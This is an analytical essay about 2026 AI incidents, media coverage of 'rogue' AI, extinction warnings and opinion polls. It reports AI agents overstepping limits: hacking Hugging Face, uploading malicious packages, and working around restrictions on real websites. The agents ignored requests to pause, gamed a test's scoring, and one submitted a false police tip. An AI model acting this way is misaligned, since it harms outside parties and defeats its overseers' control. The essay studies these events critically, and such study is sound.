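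Failing to forbid something is also not the same as ordering it. If a manager tells a salesman to win a contract and the salesman forges his references, the salesman can't defend himself by pointing out that nobody ruled out forgery. This defence is even weaker for the Hugging Face agents, because they had been told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. In their favour, they also received requests from other agents, and OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in some settings.

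Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their outputs also more often described the situation as a test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

### Anthropic's own disclosures

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. An outside company's test environment had connected the models to the internet by mistake. In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software.

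Anthropic blamed Claude's tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, which the company calls "biased reasoning", and its willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which it calls "recklessness". An honest mistake about the evidence could excuse an agent, but less so if the agent tends to make the mistake that lets it continue.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

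In one of these actions, in July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A headline about a rogue AI lying to murder detectives would have been close to literally true, but it would have missed the police's complaint about the delay.

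### What the headlines added

The press quickly took up the word "rogue". Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face break-in a "rogue AI incident". In *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, Dunton (2026) wrote that the models in the British test "went rogue". Scientific American headlined its article on the same test *AI agents went rogue again*. The word "again" suggests a second escape, although the AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access.

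A Fortune reporter compared Hugging Face's technical account of the attack to a "sci-fi novel". Beneath the company's first disclosure, one commenter wrote that the attack was "literally the plot of terminator 2", and another suggested *Terminator 3*.

OpenAI's agents were much more like Wiener's war-game machine than like Skynet in *The Terminator*. Skynet sets out to destroy people, while the agents seem to have paid people very little attention. They ignored Hugging Face's interests because those interests didn't affect the test score.

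Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) used the headings "They built an organization" and "They sacrificed their own". The first is roughly right, since the agents divided up work and took orders from coordinators. But they also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent invited vetoes on a risky plan, waited about forty seconds and went ahead. The investigators warn that their AI assistant may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

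The word "sacrificed" in the Axios heading refers to agents that risked failing a test or crashing their own runs, and many of them already expected to fail. Agents used the word in their own messages, along with "permadeath", a term from video games. Wijk and colleagues write of "altruism", and OpenAI of a "swarm" and an "ecosystem". Because much of the most dramatic language came from the agents and the people investigating them, a reporter could quote the reports faithfully and still give readers the impression that the agents were loyal creatures dying for one another.

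Fortune also used the subheading "OpenAI was not aware its agents were hacking Hugging Face". This is accurate, but it makes OpenAI sound more innocent than it was, because some of its staff had known for weeks that agents were passing messages and getting onto the internet.

### The argument over "rogue"

The phrase "going rogue" has several critics, including the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio, the columnist Parmy Olson, the computer scientist Cal Newport and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. They argue that it falsely attributes intention to the machine and hides the negligence of the company that ran it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan disagree. They argue that a system that pursues a goal nobody wanted it to pursue is a real danger, whether or not it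 feels anything.

The critics are right about OpenAI. The company knew that agents had abused this test, resumed it without its best monitors, and used a model whose training had rewarded cheating. The agents were doing, on a much larger scale, what had earned them high scores in training. Calling them "rogue" is therefore misleading in more than tone, because it implies that they departed from what they had been taught.

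Whether the phrase wrongly implies an intention depends on what "intention" means. If it means a conscious wish, there is no good evidence that the agents had one. They wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found the message board, but a model trained on human writing would probably produce such words whether or not it felt anything.

Intention can also mean steering towards a result, which requires no feelings, and there is plenty of evidence that the agents did this. When they met an obstacle, they looked for a way round it, over several days and across hundreds of separate runs. The agent that had handed out so many assignments was pursuing the possibility that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When others reported that they were not, it seemed to drop the attack rather than look for anything else worth taking. It is useful to call passing the test the agents' "goal" in this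 sense, because assuming that they were trying to pass it would have helped predict what they did next.

So both sides can be right about July. They disagree more about how to prevent a repeat. If the cause was negligence, better sandboxes and monitoring should be enough. If the models tend to pursue unwanted goals, that tendency will remain wherever companies use them, including places with worse security than OpenAI's.

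OpenAI's later experiments partly support both sides. When OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. This strongly supports blaming the set-up. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent started the July message board. This calculation is rough, because OpenAI measured how likely a model was to attack, not how many would join a group. Still, companies now run so many agents that even a rare tendency can matter.

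Agents running on the same model, with the same kind of task and access to the same message board, sometimes refused to join the attack. This complicates both accounts, because neither the set-up nor the model led every agent to attack.

Dropping "rogue" doesn't solve the problem by itself. "OpenAI hacks Hugging Face" would name the company, but it would suggest that staff had ordered the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He is quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, whose headline was about as accurate as anyone could be on 21 July. It says nothing about OpenAI's own failures, most of which came out a month later. With the August reports in hand, an editor could rewrite it as:

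"OpenAI restarted test after AI agents abused it; next batch hacked Hugging Face"

This version describes one action by the company and one by the agents, both of which appear in the records. It leaves out the motive because the published accounts differ on it. It is still a little hard on OpenAI, which, before restarting the test, had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, so the article would need to mention those fixes near the top.

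## How did warnings of human extinction come to dominate the news in September 2026?

Warnings that AI could kill everyone led the news in September 2026 because people inside the AI companies made them publicly within days of one another, soon after readers learned how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that drew more than 100 million views. By 14 September, the heads of three AI companies had backed slower development, and President Donald Trump had called the danger a hoax.

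Little of this was new. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and the companies and their staff had been talking about a slowdown all summer. Anthropic raised the idea in early June, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of four AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

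### Coxon resigns

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for three years, mostly at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted anything. The Journal ran the story on its front page.

Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he expected AI systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that the people developing the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. News outlets focused on that last statement, which describes his colleagues' beliefs, not his own forecast.

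Two senior colleagues quickly confirmed it in posts that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI to pursue the aims people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising very capable AI, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

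The early reports contained small errors that each made the warning sound a little weightier. Fortune's headline on Huamani's article referred to what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", although the article correctly divided those years between two companies. Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Axios opened with the claim that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Only Coxon had given that date, and Hubinger's ten-year timeframe extends to 2036.

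Two more departures made the news that weekend. Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, was joining METR, the group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Josh Engels was leaving Google DeepMind for the same group. *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on the departures, says that Engels puts the chance of losing control of AI above 20%. Some writers presented both men as following Coxon's example, but Benton (2026) says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he had left two weeks earlier and that Coxon's resignation only prompted him to explain why.

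### The company heads ask for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, as I. J. Good had predicted in 1965, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

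He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

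Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said he would commit to similar outside oversight. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote, "Dario is right." *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) described the three as calling for a global slowdown. That is roughly correct, though Amodei had put global coordination last and had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

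Amodei's account of the July attack was more dramatic than the evidence supported. He wrote that the agents behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets "unrelated to the task at hand". Wijk and colleagues had found that most of the agents they examined attacked Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored, so the target was closely related to the task as the agents understood it. Some agents refused to take part.

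The botnet warning changed when it was reported in another language. 刘 wrote that Amodei predicted swarms of agents might take over a lot of complex work on the internet, which turned a warning about a cyberattack into a forecast about automation. Mistakes in coverage of AI can therefore make a danger sound milder as well as worse.

### Trump calls it a hoax

Trump answered on Monday 14 September with six posts on his Truth Social network. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear of an AI takeover to climate change and the investigation of his links to Russia, which he also calls hoaxes. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also argued that the United States must not lose an AI race with China.

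The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traces Trump's dismissal partly to his allies in Silicon Valley. His adviser David Sacks had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that it was a coordinated "psyop" (a campaign of psychological manipulation) connected with the elections.

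A week later, Trump again said that robots would not be attacking anyone soon and promised to speed up work on superintelligence, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). By repeatedly attacking the warnings, he also helped keep them in the news.

### Why this warning spread

Several better-known people had resigned with similar warnings but reached far fewer readers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the view counts. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with the words "the world is in peril" and drew about one million views in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, had left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about the risk.

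Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against data centres during 2026 and so were ready to hear the worst about the companies that build them. Coxon instead told Wired that it was "basically a question of timing", because several AI agents had recently escaped from test environments. Both explanations fit Sharma, who posted before the July attack and while opinion on data centres was only beginning to turn. Neither fully explains why the July statement, which had more than a thousand signatures and came a week after OpenAI's admission, got so much less attention. Perhaps a young man resigning is a better story than a petition. The full report on the attack had also come out by the time he resigned.

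Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade" as an explanation. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term for a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start almost by accident and can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or wrong.

Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent who rarely agrees with Cruz, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. These reactions gave political reporters a reason to cover a subject they had mostly left to technology reporters.

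### Did the press say that software had become aware?

Trump's robots "marching into our Cities" resemble *The Terminator* much more than anything Coxon wrote. The technology journalist Karl Bode, who despises Trump, also spent much of his effort refuting a claim the researchers had not made. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software "had gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everyone.

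The reports do not support this. The Associated Press article by Huamani, Axios's reports on the resignation, the AFP news agency stories carried by Gulf News and RTL Today, and Lichtenberg's analysis in Fortune all describe systems that people might fail to control. None says that any software is conscious or has human-level awareness. 刘 explicitly warns readers that the recent experiments do not show that AI has a consciousness of its own. Even Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, one of the most alarmed articles of the month, says that AI agents "are not living beings" and can't feel excitement. Bode does name the New York Times, but he accuses it of calling Coxon's resignation a "rebellion" that would "change everything", which is excitable language but makes no claim about awareness.

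Ten days earlier, Bode (2026) had attributed the idea to the researchers themselves in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. He wrote that Coxon believed software could soon gain awareness, and that Hubinger had put the chance of it going "sentient" and killing everyone at more than 10%. Hubinger's post doesn't mention sentience, and neither do the parts of Coxon's posts that the news reports quote.

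Bode may have been reacting to the way these researchers talk. Coxon told Axios that models "know when they're being tested" and think about it, and Benton wrote of AI systems that may have "drives and desires". Lynch and colleagues had seen Gemini write that it might be in a test, but a model can write that without experiencing anything. Most newspaper readers have no reason to know this, so a reporter who quotes the word "know" could add a line explaining it.

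Bode's mistake weakens his argument more than it embarrasses the press. He argues at length, and correctly, that there is no evidence of conscious software, but the warning did not depend on consciousness.

### Do these people have the standing to predict extinction?

Bode also objects that the sources lacked "the experience, wisdom, or credentials" to predict extinction. He mentions that Coxon was 27 and Hubinger 29, and that AI researchers are not sociologists, anthropologists or historians. He emphasizes Coxon's four months at Anthropic but not Coxon's years at OpenAI. He mocks Coxon for telling Fox News that doomsday predictions about global warming were overplayed.

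Coxon's three years inside two companies qualified him well to report what people there believe, and senior colleagues backed him up. That experience qualified him much less well to predict the fate of humanity, as he also did, but it is hard to say who would be better qualified, because nobody has a professional record in forecasting human extinction. A historian knows more than Coxon about how societies collapse, but less about what the next model will be able to do. Readers who give more weight to age and eminence can consider Hinton, who has both and put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%.

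Axios argued that it would be "reckless" to ignore the warnings, since staff see models that the public has not seen. This is a good reason to listen to insiders in general, but it does not help Coxon much because, as Gizmodo noted, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon produced no emails, named no leader who should resign, and gave no example of an executive ignoring a warning sign.

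Coxon's answers support part of that complaint. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what pressure would make it do later. This is a much milder criticism than his statement that neither company was acting responsibly. He could reply that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible, however careful a company is, but that is a judgement about the race rather than something he witnessed.

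David Futrelle, writing in The Nation, bases the case on events rather than credentials. He compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one in the kitchen can assume there are more. Anthropic and Meta made disclosures after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI admitted that its agents had also hacked a German wiki. On 11 September, OpenAI confirmed that the agents had reached RubyGems, a library of code used across the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

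These incidents are much better evidence than anyone's credentials. They show that agents from several companies do unauthorised things, and that outsiders sometimes find out before the companies say anything. They don't show how likely such behaviour is to end in extinction. Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, who felt the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an expert's impression of how far the agents got, but a reader could easily mistake it for a 50% chance of a takeover.

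In *The Media Is Failing Us* (November 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres discussed the ideology of the people reporters were quoting. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, had complained in September that the warnings came from a circle around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists prioritize preventing human extinction. Stoller called them "a quasi-religious order" who believe that very rational elites can guide humanity.

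Such connections matter mainly because people from one circle do not provide independent confirmation. Hubinger, Marks and Benton had all worked on safety at the same company, and people who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to take such jobs. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what a typical engineer at Anthropic thinks. Coxon is a slightly better witness on this point than the colleagues who supported him, because he worked on pretraining rather than safety. Still, people who share an ideology are not necessarily wrong, and explaining where a belief came from does not replace examining the reasons for it.

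### Were the warnings marketing?

Many sceptics thought that the warnings were advertising, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, and investors like powerful products. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had already said of Anthropic's June proposal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Musk for one would never agree to it. Three months later, Musk did endorse the idea, in a three-word statement.

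The timing looked suspicious because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks, at a valuation that Stoller put at multiple trillions of dollars. OpenAI was considering its own sale. Sanders treated the warnings as an admission, saying that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". Sceptics argued that the admission did not hurt the people making it, which made it less convincing.

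Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have become his to keep, and said that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest in the industry because he held shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise their value.

刘 reports Coxon's explanation of why the leaders would keep building their product if they believe it could kill everyone. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risk. People at Anthropic, he said, understood it well but did not trust anyone else to act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He thought this was an arrogant gamble. I. J. Good and Kevin Warwick both expected competition to work this way. This reasoning means that a company's refusal to stop is weak evidence that its warnings are insincere.

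Trump's version of the charge that the warnings are marketing contradicts the usual one. Most people who make the charge think the companies want regulation because it would burden smaller rivals. Trump asked why the companies would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Regulation might help a company against smaller rivals or bankrupt it, depending on what it required, but the same rules could not do both.

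Later reporting bears on whether the fear was real. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report is consistent with Coxon's claim that people say such things privately, though a sceptic could still point out that claiming to have secret models far more powerful than those on sale is also good advertising.

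On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

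It is hard to see this as marketing, since a company cannot earn money from a model it won't sell. But it does not prove that Amodei fears extinction. The release pause addresses misuse by customers, so it would make sense even for a company that thought losing control was impossible. The training delay is better evidence, but it is short, and smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Bode had written in September that nobody was actually pacing the frontier. By December that was no longer quite true, although such a short delay may not count as pacing.

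The public was less cynical than many commentators. When a Politico poll asked whether AI leaders believe their own warnings, about half of respondents thought they did, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The choice is somewhat artificial, because a person can believe a warning and also notice that it is good for business. Neither answer shows whether the danger is real, since a warning's accuracy doesn't depend on the motives of the person giving it.

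### Who writes the rules?

*Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) argues that the immediate danger is that the people building AI will decide how the rest of society governs it. This is Stoller's main criticism, and it holds even if every warning was sincere. He accuses executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic", but grants that the technology is improving and that some dangerous events had happened. He first published the essay on 11 September, the day before Amodei's proposal appeared.

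The proposal partly confirmed his fear. Under its second step, the companies would set common standards and agree on how fast to advance. In most industries, competitors who agree to limit output are breaking the law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The agreement might still be a good one, but a company that is ahead, as Anthropic is, has more to gain from limiting the pace than one that is trying to catch up.

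The first step answers Stoller better, since outside evaluators could report incidents that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, but Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily, and they would have no legal power over it unless a government gave them some. This is why Amodei also asks governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other frontier companies. METR, his example of an evaluator, had investigated OpenAI on terms they negotiated together, and it was now recruiting from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who have built these systems are probably the best at inspecting them, though they will sometimes have friends at the companies they inspect.

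Futrelle takes the danger much more seriously than Stoller does but wants the same remedy. The subheading of his article is a call to be afraid "and regulate aggressively". Sanders also accepted the warnings, and concluded that Congress should stop the companies rather than let them manage the problem. People can therefore believe in the risk without supporting self-regulation. The companies benefit from the warnings in the way Stoller describes only if governments do nothing further, and Trump, who favoured doing nothing most firmly, dismissed the warnings entirely.

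### How a figure like 10% is made

In a broadcast carried by KLCC (2026), an NPR interviewer found it hard to tell how seriously to take Coxon's warning. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Both were honest, but reporters could have explained more about what the numbers were.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly one person expects something to happen. It cannot come from counting past cases, as an insurer's estimate of house fires does, because humanity has never died out. A person can still estimate the probability carefully by dividing the event into steps and judging how likely each one is.

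Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a severe loss of control: the ability to undermine control, a tendency to do so, and the necessary access. Extinction requires a fourth step, that the loss of control kills everyone. If someone gives each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, multiplying the four gives 13%, close to Hubinger's figure. At 40% per step the result is less than 3%, and at 80% it is 41%. These inputs are invented, but they show how people who agree on the facts can reach very different estimates. Hubinger's post gave only the result, so a reporter who wanted to test the figure could have asked for the steps behind it.

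News reports also put different events side by side as if they were the same forecast.

| Person | Chance | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | A catastrophe caused by AI | None mentioned by Lichtenberg |
| Josh Engels | More than 20% | People lose control of AI | None mentioned by 刘 |

Engels's figure is the highest, but he may not be more pessimistic than Hubinger, since people could lose control of AI without dying out. Stoller also rounded Hubinger's "more than 10%" down to 10%, and wrote that Hubinger had spoken for most Anthropic employees. Hubinger had written "we" without saying how many people that included.

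It would also have helped to say whether an estimate assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are. If a warning persuades them to slow down, the danger should fall, and humanity's survival won't show that the warning was wrong. An estimate of 10% already implies that humanity will probably survive, so survival would be only weak evidence against it. Forecasters can earn trust by correctly predicting nearer events. Amodei made one such prediction when he wrote that a swarm might be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027.

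Headlines focused on the 10% chance of extinction in Hubinger's post, but the most useful sentence was about Anthropic having no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Nobody can check the 10% figure, whereas a reporter can ask a company to show its plan and ask people outside the company whether it would work.

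## How many people fear losing control of AI?

Most Americans worry about AI acting against people when pollsters ask about it, but far fewer rank it as their main worry, and hardly anyone mentions it unprompted. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% were concerned AI could threaten human survival. Only 33% worried more about autonomous agents than about people using AI to do harm. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that just 1% of voters mentioned fears the pollsters classed as science fiction when describing their feelings about AI in June.

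Quinnipiac's was one of six national polls on AI that appeared within about a month of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of Politico's poll, conducted by the London firm Public First. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) most directly covers the fear of AI acting on its own. The other three polls dealt more with how serious the risks are and what companies and governments should do: YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted for The Economist; a Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026); and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

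The questions below follow the published reports, which may shorten what people actually heard or read.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults, online | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% say no |
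| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | Americans | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 8 in 10 say extremely or very important |
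| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | Which concerns you more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | Humans 52%, agents 33% |

### Why 73%, 63% and 33% can all be true

In Politico's poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, counting the top three answers together. This is compatible with the finding that 33% worried more about autonomous agents, because a person can see that risk without worrying more about agents.

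The same person could be part of the 73% and the 63% but not the 33% without contradicting herself. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. She might well tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because that is an alarming chance of extinction, and she might tell Politico that the risk is moderate. If she also thinks that terrorists using AI to design a disease are a bigger danger than AI agents attacking people unprompted, she will pick human misuse when she has to choose.

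Quinnipiac's survival question measures concern about something that "could potentially" happen. People may be concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. Politico instead asked how large the risk is, but "moderate" could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another.

The survival question also did not specify how AI would threaten humanity. The terrorists the bus driver mentioned would threaten it without any loss of control over AI. Since 73% of adults were concerned about survival and 52% were more worried about misuse, which adds up to 125%, at least 25% must have been in both groups. The true overlap is probably a good deal larger.

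The 33% figure undercounts people who fear autonomous AI because it leaves out everyone who fears it but fears misuse more. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A better rough estimate of the share who worry about this at all is therefore more than half, rather than a third.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit the choice Quinnipiac offered very well either. Someone who followed it closely could reasonably blame the agents or the humans.

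Distrust of the people in charge may be one reason that misuse came out ahead, since people who distrust them might worry about AI even if humans could always shut it down. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* describes a similar result from the Pew Research Center, in which 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it.

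In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", but it is hard to believe that one adult in six expects extinction. Some probably meant only that AI almost certainly *could* destroy humanity, and others may have picked the strongest answer to show that they disliked AI. Taken literally, "almost certain" is far more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which made headlines, though I. J. Good at his most pessimistic might have agreed with it.

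Landymore (2026) reported Politico's results under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but seeing a moderate risk is different from feeling terror. YouGov (2026) found much milder feelings when it asked Americans that spring how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose several words. 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

### How the available answers change the result

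The share of people who are negative about AI can vary considerably with the answers a poll offers. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 53% said more harm. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, and about half were unsure or gave no answer.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults that summer, also found that 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years. Another 35% expected equal amounts of good and bad, an option that Quinnipiac did not report offering. WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reported an October poll in which 57% had a negative view. Most or all of the difference between September's 39% and October's 57% could come from the change of question, so a newspaper that compared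 the two could mistakenly report a dramatic collapse in support.

Questions about the pace of development show the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 16% were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll in September, almost the same share, 64%, said "too fast", but 27% said "about right" and hardly anyone was undecided. Some people with no opinion probably say "about right" if the pollster doesn't make it easy to say they are unsure.

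People are more divided over what to do about it. Quinnipiac gave them four options, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and carrying on, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose carrying on. Many of that 48% would presumably have chosen a slowdown if Politico had offered one, since CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it. Reuters/Ipsos asked only whether slowing down would be good or bad, and 55% said good while 13% said bad.

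The answers to Politico's two questions imply that at least 15% of adults saw a moderate or greater risk that AI could destroy humanity but did not choose the pause.

The highest numbers come from questions that give people little reason to disagree. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That result is useful to a politician drafting a law, but it is a poor measure of fear, because people want protection even from dangers they don't expect, such as a fire at the office. The same is true of AP-NORC's finding that 8 in 10 respondents thought the government should keep AI under human control.

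Adding a condition to a question also raises the share of people who report concern. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects companies to install those safeguards could still agree with that statement.

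### Why do 79% feel in control of technology?

In a June 2026 Fox News poll, 79% of registered voters said they controlled technology, and 20% said technology controlled them. This appears at first to contradict nearly everything above.

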